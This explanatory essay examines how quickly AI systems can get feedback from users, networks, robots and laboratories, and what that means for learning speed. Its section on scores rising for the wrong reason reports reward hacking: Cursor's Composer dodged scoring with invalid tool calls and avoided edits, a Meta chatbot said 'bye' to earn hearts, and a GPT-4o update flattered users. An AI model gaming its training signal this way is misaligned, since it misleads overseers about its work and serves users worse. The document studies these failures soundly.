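*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people on a standard test of customer-service agents. The simulated users made the work too easy, which inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. The test's automatic scores were unrelated to people's opinions of the service, so an agent could raise its score for a long time without users becoming more satisfied.

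No simple correction will fix the errors that come from testing agents with simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulations overestimated the agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the language model that played the user moved success rates by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

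More data on real people would help, but the forum post *Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take-off* observes that it arrives only at human speed. Companies can make up for much of that slowness by holding millions of conversations at once, but they still have to wait to see delayed effects, such as how advice turns out a year later.

### Does a good simulator need the data it is meant to replace?

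According to Transformer, sceptics argue that today's models don't understand messy real settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and won't until they have such data. Optimists reply that a small amount of real data may be enough.

The robot experiments mostly support the optimists. A simulator only has to start out good enough to train a controller worth trying on a real robot, because the controller's failures then show where the simulator is wrong. Google's arms needed 5,000 real attempts instead of 580,000, and ANYmal's motors needed four minutes of recordings. *WorldSample* found that data from the robot's own practice improved its world model more than demonstrations did, probably because the practice included failures and recoveries.

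But the corrections have to happen one after another, because each improved controller gets into situations that the previous one never reached. Suppose a simulator gets the outcome wrong in 20 percent of attempts, and each round of real practice halves that error rate. After four rounds, the rate would be 1.25 percent. That would take four days if each round took a day, but two years if each took six months.

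Rounds take longer when failures are rare, because engineers have to wait for a failure to happen before they can replay it. Once a car has driven into a closed lane, they can replay the incident thousands of times with different cones, speeds and lighting. Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars had eleven such incidents in 40 days, or one every three or four days. A fleet of 45 cars doing the same kind of driving would have had about one a year.

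## How fast can news of the world reach an AI?

After a car drives into a closed lane, news of the mistake has to reach the AI that will learn from it. How long that takes depends on the distance, the computers at the other end, and how often anyone takes a measurement. Distance sets a physical minimum, but it usually accounts for the smallest part of the wait.

### Across the Atlantic and back

Light covers about 204,000 kilometres of optical fibre per second, a little over two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. New York and London are about 5,570 km apart, so a message and its reply take at least

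2 × 5,570 ÷ 204,000 ≈ 0.055 seconds,

or 55 milliseconds. The best cables are already close to this. Hibernia Networks, in *Hibernia Express Transatlantic Cable Route*, reports a tested round trip of under 58.95 milliseconds between data centres near the two cities. Ordinary routes are slower because cables bend and data takes detours. Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, cite a rule of thumb that internet delays are about 2.1 times what a straight fibre would allow. In June 2025 the median round trip between Microsoft's data centres in Virginia and London was 79 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's *Azure network latency*. Between South Africa and New Zealand it was about 390, more than three times the minimum for a direct fibre.

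Long-distance communication can't get much faster. In *The Case for a DNANF 1Pb/s Trans-Atlantic Submarine Cable*, Poggiolini and Poletti (2025) propose a cable with hollow fibres, in which light travels mostly through air instead of glass. This would cut a one-way crossing from 33 milliseconds to 22. Even in a vacuum, light would take about 19 milliseconds to go from New York to London. Sandberg therefore treats communication, unlike computation, as already near its physical speed limit.

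A delay of 55 milliseconds matters only when an AI has to wait for many replies in turn. A million exchanges between New York and London, each depending on the previous reply, would take about 15 hours. Inside a data centre, at 10 microseconds each, they would take 10 seconds. Such speeds are achievable. *Datacenter RPCs can be General and Fast* (Kalia, Kaminsky and Andersen, 2018) describes a system that copied data between machines in 5.5 microseconds. *Design and Empirical Evaluation of a Network-Centric, On-Premises Architecture for Earth Observation* (2026) describes a slower system for satellite data that averaged 50 to 70 microseconds per round trip, or about a minute for a million.

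An AI can often avoid the 15 hours by running a copy of its program in London. Financial traders already do this by renting space for their computers next to an exchange's. It helps only when the answer comes from a computer in London, because a customer there would take far longer than 55 milliseconds to answer anyway.

### Waiting for the server

Most websites take much longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. In *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015), researchers fetched the basic text of 28,000 popular pages and found that the median fetch took 35 times as long as light would need for the round trip. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) measured three search services for AI agents and found median response times from 76 milliseconds to 2.7 seconds, depending on the service and how quickly the requests came. An agent that works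 through a browser is slower still, averaging 3.66 seconds per click in *MyAG* (2026).

Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, timed an agent that answered questions by exploring real websites. It took a median of about six seconds to fetch a page and extract its contents. At that rate, fetching a million pages one after another would take 69 days. The web accounted for up to 53.7 percent of the agent's running time. At that share, by Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast language model would have made the agent less than twice as fast. The web's share depends on the task. In *Earth-Agent* (2025), an agent that analyses satellite data spent 73 percent of its time waiting for its language model when that model was GPT, so a faster model would help it much more.

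Bian and colleagues cut the time an agent spends waiting on the web by a factor of up to 3.2. While the main model is thinking, a smaller one predicts which link it will choose and fetches that page in advance. If the main model thought faster, there would be less time to load pages while it was thinking, so the method would save less. The agent could fetch every link instead, but the front pages they studied had a median of 81 links. If each of those led to a page with 81 more, looking two clicks ahead would mean fetching about 6,600 pages.

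Many websites also limit how often a visitor can request data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission limits each user of its company filings to 10 requests per second, however many computers the user has. At that rate, a million requests would take almost 28 hours, longer than a million transatlantic exchanges made one at a time.

### More data, same delay

Throughput has far more room to improve than latency. *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (2026) describes a link between Atlanta and Tokyo that carries 100 gigabits per second, or about 1.1 petabytes a day at full capacity. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, collects between two and three billion pages in a typical monthly crawl. The link could carry those pages, roughly 400 terabytes, in nine hours. An agent that reads one page every six seconds reads 14,400 pages a day, while the crawl averages about 80 million because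 it fetches many at once.

Filling a link with data does not make a single answer come back sooner, and the Atlanta–Tokyo round trip still takes about 150 milliseconds. The cable that Poggiolini and Poletti propose would carry about twice as much data as Anjana, a transatlantic cable completed in 2024. Engineers could double that again by adding fibres, but replies would not arrive any sooner.

Long delays can even reduce throughput. The usual internet protocol, TCP, slows down when data goes missing and takes several round trips to recover. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) gives the limit for one connection as

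1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √share of packets lost).

A single connection can carry about half a gigabit per second when packets are large (9,000 bytes), the round trip takes 56 milliseconds and one packet in 100,000 is lost. Even if only one packet in a million is lost, a sender needs about 256 parallel connections to fill a 400-gigabit link.

An AI can sometimes save time by sending its questions together instead of waiting for each reply. Picking out one of a million explanations takes 20 yes-or-no questions, or 1.1 seconds if they are asked one at a time at 55 milliseconds each. But if the explanations are numbered in binary and the other computer knows which one is right, the AI can ask for all 20 digits at once, because no digit depends on another, and have the answer after one round trip. It can't do this when each reply determines what is worth asking next, as when it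 is looking for a fault in an unfamiliar machine.

### How often is there something new?

A fast connection is little use if nobody has taken a new measurement. This table compares some common sources with the 55-millisecond round trip:

| Source | Usual gap between new readings | New York–London round trips in that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Price quotes for a heavily traded share | Milliseconds, while the exchange is open | Less than one |
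| Automatic weather station at an American airport | 1 minute | 1,100 |
| American weather satellite, full view of the Earth | 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| GDELT, a database of world news | 15 minutes | 16,000 |
| Sentinel-2 satellite image of a particular field | 5 days | 7.9 million |
| US unemployment rate | 1 month | 47 million |
| US gross domestic product (GDP) | 3 months | 140 million |

Some measurements are already old when they arrive. The first estimate of American GDP normally comes out about four weeks after the quarter ends, so a slump in early July first shows up in the GDP figures in late October. Publishers can add further delay. Microsoft measures the network latency between its data centres every minute but updates its public tables only every six to nine months.

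An AI can get hints about the economy from card payments, job adverts and electricity use before official statistics come out. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta already revises its running estimate of GDP growth several times a month. But checking how good the estimate was requires the official figure, which comes out four times a year.

Measuring more often helps less than one might expect, because readings taken close together are nearly the same. Suppose a thermometer takes a reading every minute, and successive readings have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move exactly together. If the correlation falls to r² after two minutes, r³ after three and so on, the uncertainty in the average is larger than for independent readings. Its variance grows by a factor of

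1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r).

For estimating the average, n readings are therefore worth only about n(1 − r) ÷ (1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.99, a day's 1,440 readings are worth about seven. Changing how often the same thermometer takes a reading makes almost no difference:

| Readings | Number in a day | Correlation between neighbours | Worth in independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
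| Every hour | 24 | 0.55 | 7.0 |
| Every minute | 1,440 | 0.99 | 7.2 |
| Every second | 86,400 | 0.9998 | 7.2 |

Frequent readings still help detect sudden changes. A smoke detector that checked the air once an hour would measure the average amount of smoke quite well, but it could detect a fire too late to save the house.

Another problem, according to Sandberg, is that the world is dim and noisy to very fast sensors. If a camera pixel receives 10,000 particles of light per second, a one-second exposure has a random error of about 1 percent. A one-millisecond exposure catches only about ten particles, and its error is over 30 percent.

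Adding sensors in new places usually gives more information than speeding up old ones, because readings from distant places are less alike. A thousand thermometers spread around the world give far more information than a thousand in one town. But more sensors can't make a slow process run faster. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, comes every two to seven years, and nobody can learn how the next one differs from the last until it happens.

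A quick report can also be wrong. Sandberg notes that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place forty years earlier. Traders had a strong reason to act before checking, because those who waited would lose the trade to faster rivals. An AI deciding how to change itself is under less pressure to react within milliseconds and could wait for a second source. Its speed would then depend more on how much evidence it needs before acting than on how fast its connection is.

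### Fast minds in a slow world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what this would be like for a very fast mind in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human brain. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and if a friend dropped a teacup it would watch the cup fall for several hours. (A one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

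The 55-millisecond round trip to London would feel like 55 seconds to a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours. A daily newspaper would seem to arrive every 2.7 years, and the monthly unemployment rate every 83 years. At a million times human speed, a round-trip message to the other side of the Earth would seem to take three days, according to *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Bostrom expected that very fast minds working together would move into the same building to reduce these delays.

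According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, he also thought that such a mind could partly cope by being tiny or virtual. Being tiny helps because, as Sandberg notes, the response time of many physical systems is proportional to their size, so a robot arm a millimetre long might respond a thousand times faster than one a metre long. But a smaller arm would not make a cell divide sooner.

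*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes a hypothetical society of simulated minds living in a simulated world on ever faster computers. If the minds and their world sped up together, the inhabitants would notice only that everything outside seemed to slow down. People outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. Hutter distinguished this increase in speed from an increase in intelligence. The society could make great progress in mathematics, but it would learn about our world no faster than we sent it data.

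Loosemore and Goertzel dismiss delays caused by the speed of light, and they are right about delays within a single machine. They assume neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond. A machine 1,000 times faster would do so once a microsecond. Light travels about 200 metres through fibre in that time, so the machine could fill a large building. If it were split between New York and London, each one-way message would take as long as 27,000 of these exchanges. Loosemore and Goertzel also argue that AIs would seldom sit idle waiting for a free channel to one another, because research divides into many separate problems.

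That second argument also applies to waiting for the world. A commenter on the forum post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* objects that a fast AI wouldn't necessarily be impatient. If the result is worth having, the AI can wait for it, however long that feels, and meanwhile work on something else or switch itself off. This is right, so an AI with thousands of projects would waste very little thinking time. But each project would still take as long as its results take to arrive one after another. If one needs ten monthly figures, each to test a theory revised in light of the last, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster will still need most of a year to finish it.

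## How fast can a model in use learn from people and software online?

Software companies can get some feedback much more often than once a month, because their customers react to a product all day. Most AI companies make little direct use of these reactions. They release a model and leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed until the next version. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that they are discarding their most valuable data, since only real use reveals what a model gets wrong at work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is an exception, and has described two of its feedback loops in some detail.

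### Cursor's two loops

Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit while they type. The developer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and carry on. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it on the results. In a simplified version of their scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its average score is

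0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model trained to raise its score will therefore make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25 percent chance of success.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and developers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but were interrupted less. If they used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

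Releasing a new version of Tab and collecting the data for the next update took Cursor between 1.5 and 2 hours. The loop for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands on a developer's instructions, took about five hours in March 2026. It has six stages:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to its users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions.
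3. Software turns the responses into scores.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to adjust all the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become worse at something else.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles these gains took. The gains can't be per cycle, because an improvement of 2.28 percent every five hours would multiply the share of edits kept by about 25 in a month.

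### Why the data has to be fresh

Both loops use a method called the policy gradient. It estimates how to change the weights by taking an average of

score × the change in weights that makes the chosen action more likely,

over the actions that the current model chooses. Once an update has changed the model, the old data no longer has the right mix of actions. Suppose the old version made suggestion A 90 percent of the time and suggestion B 10 percent of the time, while the new one makes each half the time. Engineers can correct for this by counting every B in the old data five times (0.5 ÷ 0.1) and every A about 0.56 times (0.5 ÷ 0.9). But the estimate then depends heavily on a small number of Bs.

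The correction works even less well for an agent, because the ratios for successive steps multiply. If the new version is 2 percent more likely to take each of 200 steps, the whole sequence gets a weight above 50. Weighting also can't account for actions that the old version never took. Cursor avoids most of these problems by releasing each version quickly and training on what that version does.

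Live users also give a model only one attempt at each request. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an open-source reproduction of the Tab loop, points out that a developer sees one suggestion and reacts once. In mathematics, by contrast, training can compare 16 answers to the same problem. The RLinf team didn't have enough real users for its experiment, so it had another AI model rate the suggestions.

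A company with less traffic may have to use old data despite its faults. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that stores an agent's past interactions and trains on them repeatedly, because nobody can reset a real situation and run it again. In their tests, this reuse was critical to learning from few examples. Cursor needs this less, since Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in a single cycle.

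How fast a model can learn depends partly on how quickly users react. RLinf's version counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer hasn't accepted it within ten seconds, which would be less than 0.2 percent of Tab's cycle. Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour, which could be up to a fifth of its cycle. Network delay is negligible in both cases.

### Updates every few minutes

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, adverts or products that a person sees, learn from clicks much faster. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system matches each click with the data it had when it showed the item, trains on the pair immediately, and every few minutes sends the changed values to the machines that serve users. ByteDance updates only the values for particular users and items this often. The neural network that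 all users share changes more slowly, so ByteDance updates it once a day.

Copying a model's new values to the machines that serve it can take longer than learning them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes. They cut the delay from over 20 minutes to less than a second by training small additions to the model on the serving machines.

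Updating a model more often brings diminishing gains. Liu and colleagues replayed two days of advertising clicks and measured how often a model ranked a clicked advert above an unclicked one. A model without updates did so about 79.4 percent of the time. Updating every five hours raised the figure to 79.66 percent, every hour to 79.78 and every half-hour to 79.80. Five-hourly updates thus brought nearly two-thirds of the gain from half-hourly ones. The differences are small, but Yu and colleagues cite industry estimates that a 0.1 percent drop in accuracy can cost a large service millions in revenue.

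Much of this learning only keeps a system up to date, so it can learn every minute for a year without becoming more capable. In ByteDance's data, a recommender's accuracy fell quickly when its updates stopped, because people's interests and the items on offer kept changing, and it recovered when the updates resumed.

Companies have started to put language models into similar loops, though slower ones. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion weights that suggests searches on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Each day, Taobao retrains a second model on the latest records to predict clicks, then uses its predictions as scores for training the language model. In a ten-day A/B test, these daily updates raised the click rate.

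A predicted click is a quick stand-in for the outcome that matters, and improving it may not improve that outcome. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that a recommender trained to score well with a click predictor raised the time users spent looking at items by only 0.01 percent in a live test. A second method, which trained on the predictor's scores only where they seemed reliable, raised it by 0.23 percent in a separate test.

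### Learning from what people say

Conversation can teach a model more than clicks can, because people often explain what went wrong. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns from whatever follows each of its actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. A judging model scores each action +1, 0 or −1. For example, a user who asks the same question again was probably dissatisfied.

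If the reply contains a correction, such as telling the agent to check a file first, the judge turns it into a short hint. The system then works out which words the agent would probably have used if it had seen the hint, and trains the agent to favour those words without it. This gives the agent guidance on every word instead of one score for the whole response. Serving, judging and training run at the same time, so users don't wait for an update.

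The agent adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions, but the users were simulated, and simulated users tend to be easier to please than real ones. Real replies are also harder to learn from. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a reply may give no reliable reason for a lasting change, or may apply only to certain kinds of task. For example, someone who asks for a shorter email may still want a long contract.

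*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a slower loop that doesn't need scores. The method extracts general lessons from many interactions, trains the model on them and then releases it to gather more interactions. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, training changes the same weights that store a model's existing knowledge, so new lessons can overwrite old ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is a good reason for the tests that Cursor runs before each release.

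### How many reactions does it take to detect an improvement?

A company that wants to know whether a new version is better has to distinguish an improvement from luck. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a common rule of thumb for the number of trials this takes. When each trial either succeeds or fails, and the success rate is p, detecting a change of size d takes about

16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

trials of each version. The 16 reflects two usual standards: a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of size d.

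Suppose developers accept 30 percent of suggestions (p = 0.30) and a new version would raise this to 30.3 percent (d = 0.003). The test then needs about 373,000 trials of each version, or 747,000 altogether. A service that makes a million suggestions an hour would collect them in about 45 minutes, while one that makes a thousand a day would need about two years.

| Change in a 30 percent success rate | Trials of each version | Time at a million events an hour | Time at a thousand events a day |
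|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 3,700 | 27 seconds | 1 week |
| 0.3 points | 373,000 | 45 minutes | 2 years |
| 0.03 points | 37 million | 3 days | 200 years |

Detecting an improvement one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many trials. This matters more as a product gets better, if the remaining improvements are small.

Changes in rare reactions take far more trials to detect. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one version of the chatbot to earn more hearts and compared it with the original on a million prompts each. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 percent to about 19 percent. By the rule of thumb, reliably detecting a rise of that size would have taken 1.7 million prompts for each version. The real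 uncertainty is probably greater, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent although they assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. A version trained harder for hearts received 28 percent more of them, a rise much too large to be luck.

Sales are harder to measure than clicks because some customers spend far more than others. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a 15-day test on the home page of 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. A new recommender raised the value of sales by 3.4 percent, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.1 percent. Halving the width of that interval would require a test four times as long, or two months.

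A company doesn't have to prove that each update helped before making the next one. It can make ten updates, each with an effect too small to detect, and then compare the tenth version with the original. If the improvements add up, the total is ten times as large as a single improvement and takes a hundredth as many trials to detect. But a harmful change of the same size can go undetected for just as long.

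### When the score goes up for the wrong reason

Cursor caught Composer gaming its score in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, for example, a task with a 20 percent chance of success has an average score of −0.6, so avoiding a score is better. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

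In the other case, part of the score depended on Composer's edits. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but under this scoring it was never better to stop asking and start editing. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, so Cursor changed the score.

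Tab's scoring also favours doing nothing when success is unlikely. Cursor wanted this from Tab because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but Composer's users had asked for the work to be done.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in live use than in simulation, because real people notice when their work isn't done, so each attempt serves as a bug report. That is a fair point about broken tool calls, but it is less reassuring when people like the harmful behaviour. The version of Meta's chatbot that gained 28 percent more hearts used the word "bye" in 2.8 percent of its replies, up from 0.72 percent. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in some cases the chatbot said goodbye in reply after reply. Its average helpfulness score fell by about 16 percent.

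OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training scores, and that this probably contributed, along with other changes. Users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Restoring the old version took about another day. Wider use revealed the fault within days, but training faster on the same ratings would probably have made it worse.

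A slower measure might have helped in both cases. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. Training directly on whether people come back would avoid some of the problems with hearts, but each cycle would take at least two weeks.

Predicting the slow result is quicker than waiting for it, and Han and colleagues had some success doing this for hearts. Their predictor's scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each one brought. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those chatbots directly to earn hearts. The correlation is good evidence that the predictor can compare ordinary models, but much weaker evidence that it stays accurate for a model trained to get high scores from it.

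### Why longer tasks slow the loop

Jackson and colleagues expect Composer's feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks, because users may check on them only every few hours or less often. Suppose users now respond within an hour and the other stages take four hours. If a task runs for eight hours before anyone looks at the result, the cycle grows from five hours to 12, and Cursor can complete two cycles a day instead of almost five.

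If Cursor still released a new version every five hours, every eight-hour task would finish after Cursor had replaced the version that started it, so the data would no longer come entirely from the current model. Longer tasks therefore mean either slower updates or older data.

Users would also give fewer scores, though Jackson and colleagues expect each one to be clearer because the user is judging a finished piece of work. That helps show whether the whole task went well, but a single score for hundreds of steps gives little indication of which ones mattered. Wang and colleagues partly solve this by also scoring individual steps, using immediate results such as error messages. This works when a mistake has immediate, visible effects, but it wouldn't reveal an early design decision that makes the program hard to maintain a year later.

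Some tasks may take months or years to produce a result. Dwarkesh Patel gives the examples of building a business and winning a court case. Nobody can run the same court case a thousand times with small variations to find out which argument worked. An AI would have to learn such skills from very few examples or gain them from training on other tasks.

### Better behaviour or greater ability?

Most of the measured gains are in how a model behaves in one product. Tab learned when not to make a suggestion, Composer's edits suited its users slightly better, and the replies from Meta's chatbot became more cheerful. These improvements are useful, but none is evidence that a model became better at unfamiliar problems.

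Cursor's larger gains in coding ability came mainly from training new versions of its model instead of just running the five-hour loop for longer. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 on CursorBench and its successor, Composer 2, scored 61.3. Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state-of-the-art coding* attributes this to better pretraining and to reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Benchmark points and the share of edits kept measure different things, so the gains from new versions can't be directly compared in size with those from the five-hour loop.

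There is some evidence that people's reactions can teach more general skills. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's original reply with what it would have said after seeing the user's next message. Training this way on real conversations from the WildChat collection made models better at following instructions on standard benchmarks, without making them worse at other things. The conversations were recorded in advance, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained repeatedly on live conversations could keep improving.

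The five-hour cycle is also not a generation time in Ord's sense. Composer's users supplied the reactions, and Cursor's engineers designed the scores, fixed them when the model gamed them, and decided how to train the next version. For five hours to be a generation time, each new Composer would have to take over enough of that work to make the next one better.

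## How fast can robots and laboratories supply answers?

An AI can run physical experiments without a body by sending instructions over the internet to a laboratory that rents out its machines, or by controlling robots from a data centre. Companies can hire people to do whatever the machines can't. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), computers in a data centre controlled 96 two-armed robots at another site. About 98 percent of the movement commands arrived in less than a quarter of a second. A typical attempt at the robots' task took 3.2 minutes, and a person then had to put everything back. A faster connection would have saved little time, because most of the time was spent on the physical work.

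### Robots that learn by practice

Robots usually start with skills copied from people. A person guides the robot's arms through a task many times, and a neural network learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into similar movements. Practice then corrects some of the remaining mistakes.

Robots can improve at some tasks with few attempts. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success on four tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 percent within 200 attempts. Longer tasks need more. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes robots that folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Four robots made 300 attempts at folding laundry, engineers retrained the controller on the results, and the robots made 300 more. By the end, they folded 50 percent more items per hour. The box assembly had two rounds of 960 attempts each, including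 360 per round in which a person could step in. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

Much of a robot's practice session goes to things other than practicing. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained robots on the hardest few seconds of four jobs, such as driving a small screw and plugging in a network cable. The robots made 400 to 1,000 attempts at each job, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. Success at driving the screw rose from 20 to 65 percent. With the cable, half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. But at one point in the cable training, the robot had collected only five minutes of data in about 40 minutes, so moving faster during its attempts could have saved at most five minutes.

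A robot can avoid many resets if its tasks undo one another. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one robot arm eight tasks in pairs, such as putting a cube into a bowl and taking it out. An AI model used a photograph of the table to work out which tasks were possible, favoured those the robot did badly, and scored each attempt from pictures taken before and after. In a typical run, the arm made 456 attempts in six hours, about one every 47 seconds. People had to rearrange the objects 30 times, and the arm never went more than 48 minutes without help. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent.

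Adding robots speeds up learning more. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box. They made 9,834 attempts in one working day, which would have taken a single robot 96 working days. The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent on two robots that had not taken part in the training. People controlling the robots remotely succeeded 75 percent of the time.

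Fleet size mattered even when each robot practised for the same length of time. Sixteen robots reached only 86.7 percent, and practice with eight made the controller worse. This is good evidence that more trials can replace more time, at least for one well-defined job.

The fleet also saved time because each robot sent in its attempts as it finished them, and the controller kept updating while other robots worked. If every update had waited for an attempt from every robot, the slowest robot would have held up the rest, and the fleet would have made only a third as many attempts. With 16 robots, updating the controller more often helped only up to a point, and updating it every 500 training steps gave better results than every 100 or every 1,500.

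People still had to judge every attempt and reset every table. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) proposes running a similar loop on robots that are already doing useful work, so that their work doubles as practice. As sales grew, more robots would be practicing, but they would spend much of their time on things they already do well.

### Laboratories that an AI directs

In biology and chemistry, there is also a wait while something grows, reacts or heats up. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA and various chemicals, and the mixture produces whatever protein the DNA describes. Each round went as follows:

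1. GPT-5 chose the mixtures. A plastic plate with 384 small wells held 78 of them, with four copies of each, plus samples for comparison.
2. A program rejected any design that the machines couldn't carry out.
3. Ginkgo's machines filled the plates, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured how much protein each well had made.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

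The project tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

Not all of the improvement can be credited to GPT-5. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the best published recipe. The largest improvement followed these changes, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The new recipe is also less general than the headline figure suggests. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts large enough to detect with a standard test.

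OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. In this project, the biological reactions caused little of the delay. If all the plates in each round had been incubated together, six rounds of 20 hours would have taken five days, less than 3 percent of the project's six months. The first three rounds took four months and the last three took two, although the reactions were no faster. If the other work had taken only four hours per round, the whole project would have taken six days.

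Some reactions are much quicker. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a laboratory system that tried to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter. It ran reactions in tiny flowing droplets, measured the light from each product, and used each result to adjust the next recipe. It completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. If each had needed 20 hours, they would have taken 100 days in sequence. These droplet reactions are a modest example of the small, quick tests that Loosemore and Goertzel hoped a smarter experimenter would find.

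Yeast growth can't be sped up in the same way. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that forms theories about yeast, suggests experiments to test them and learns from the results. According to iXBT's *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), the system drew 1,933 predictions from nearly 60,000 known facts. Its robots grew ten separate cultures of every variant, and each batch grew for about 20 hours.

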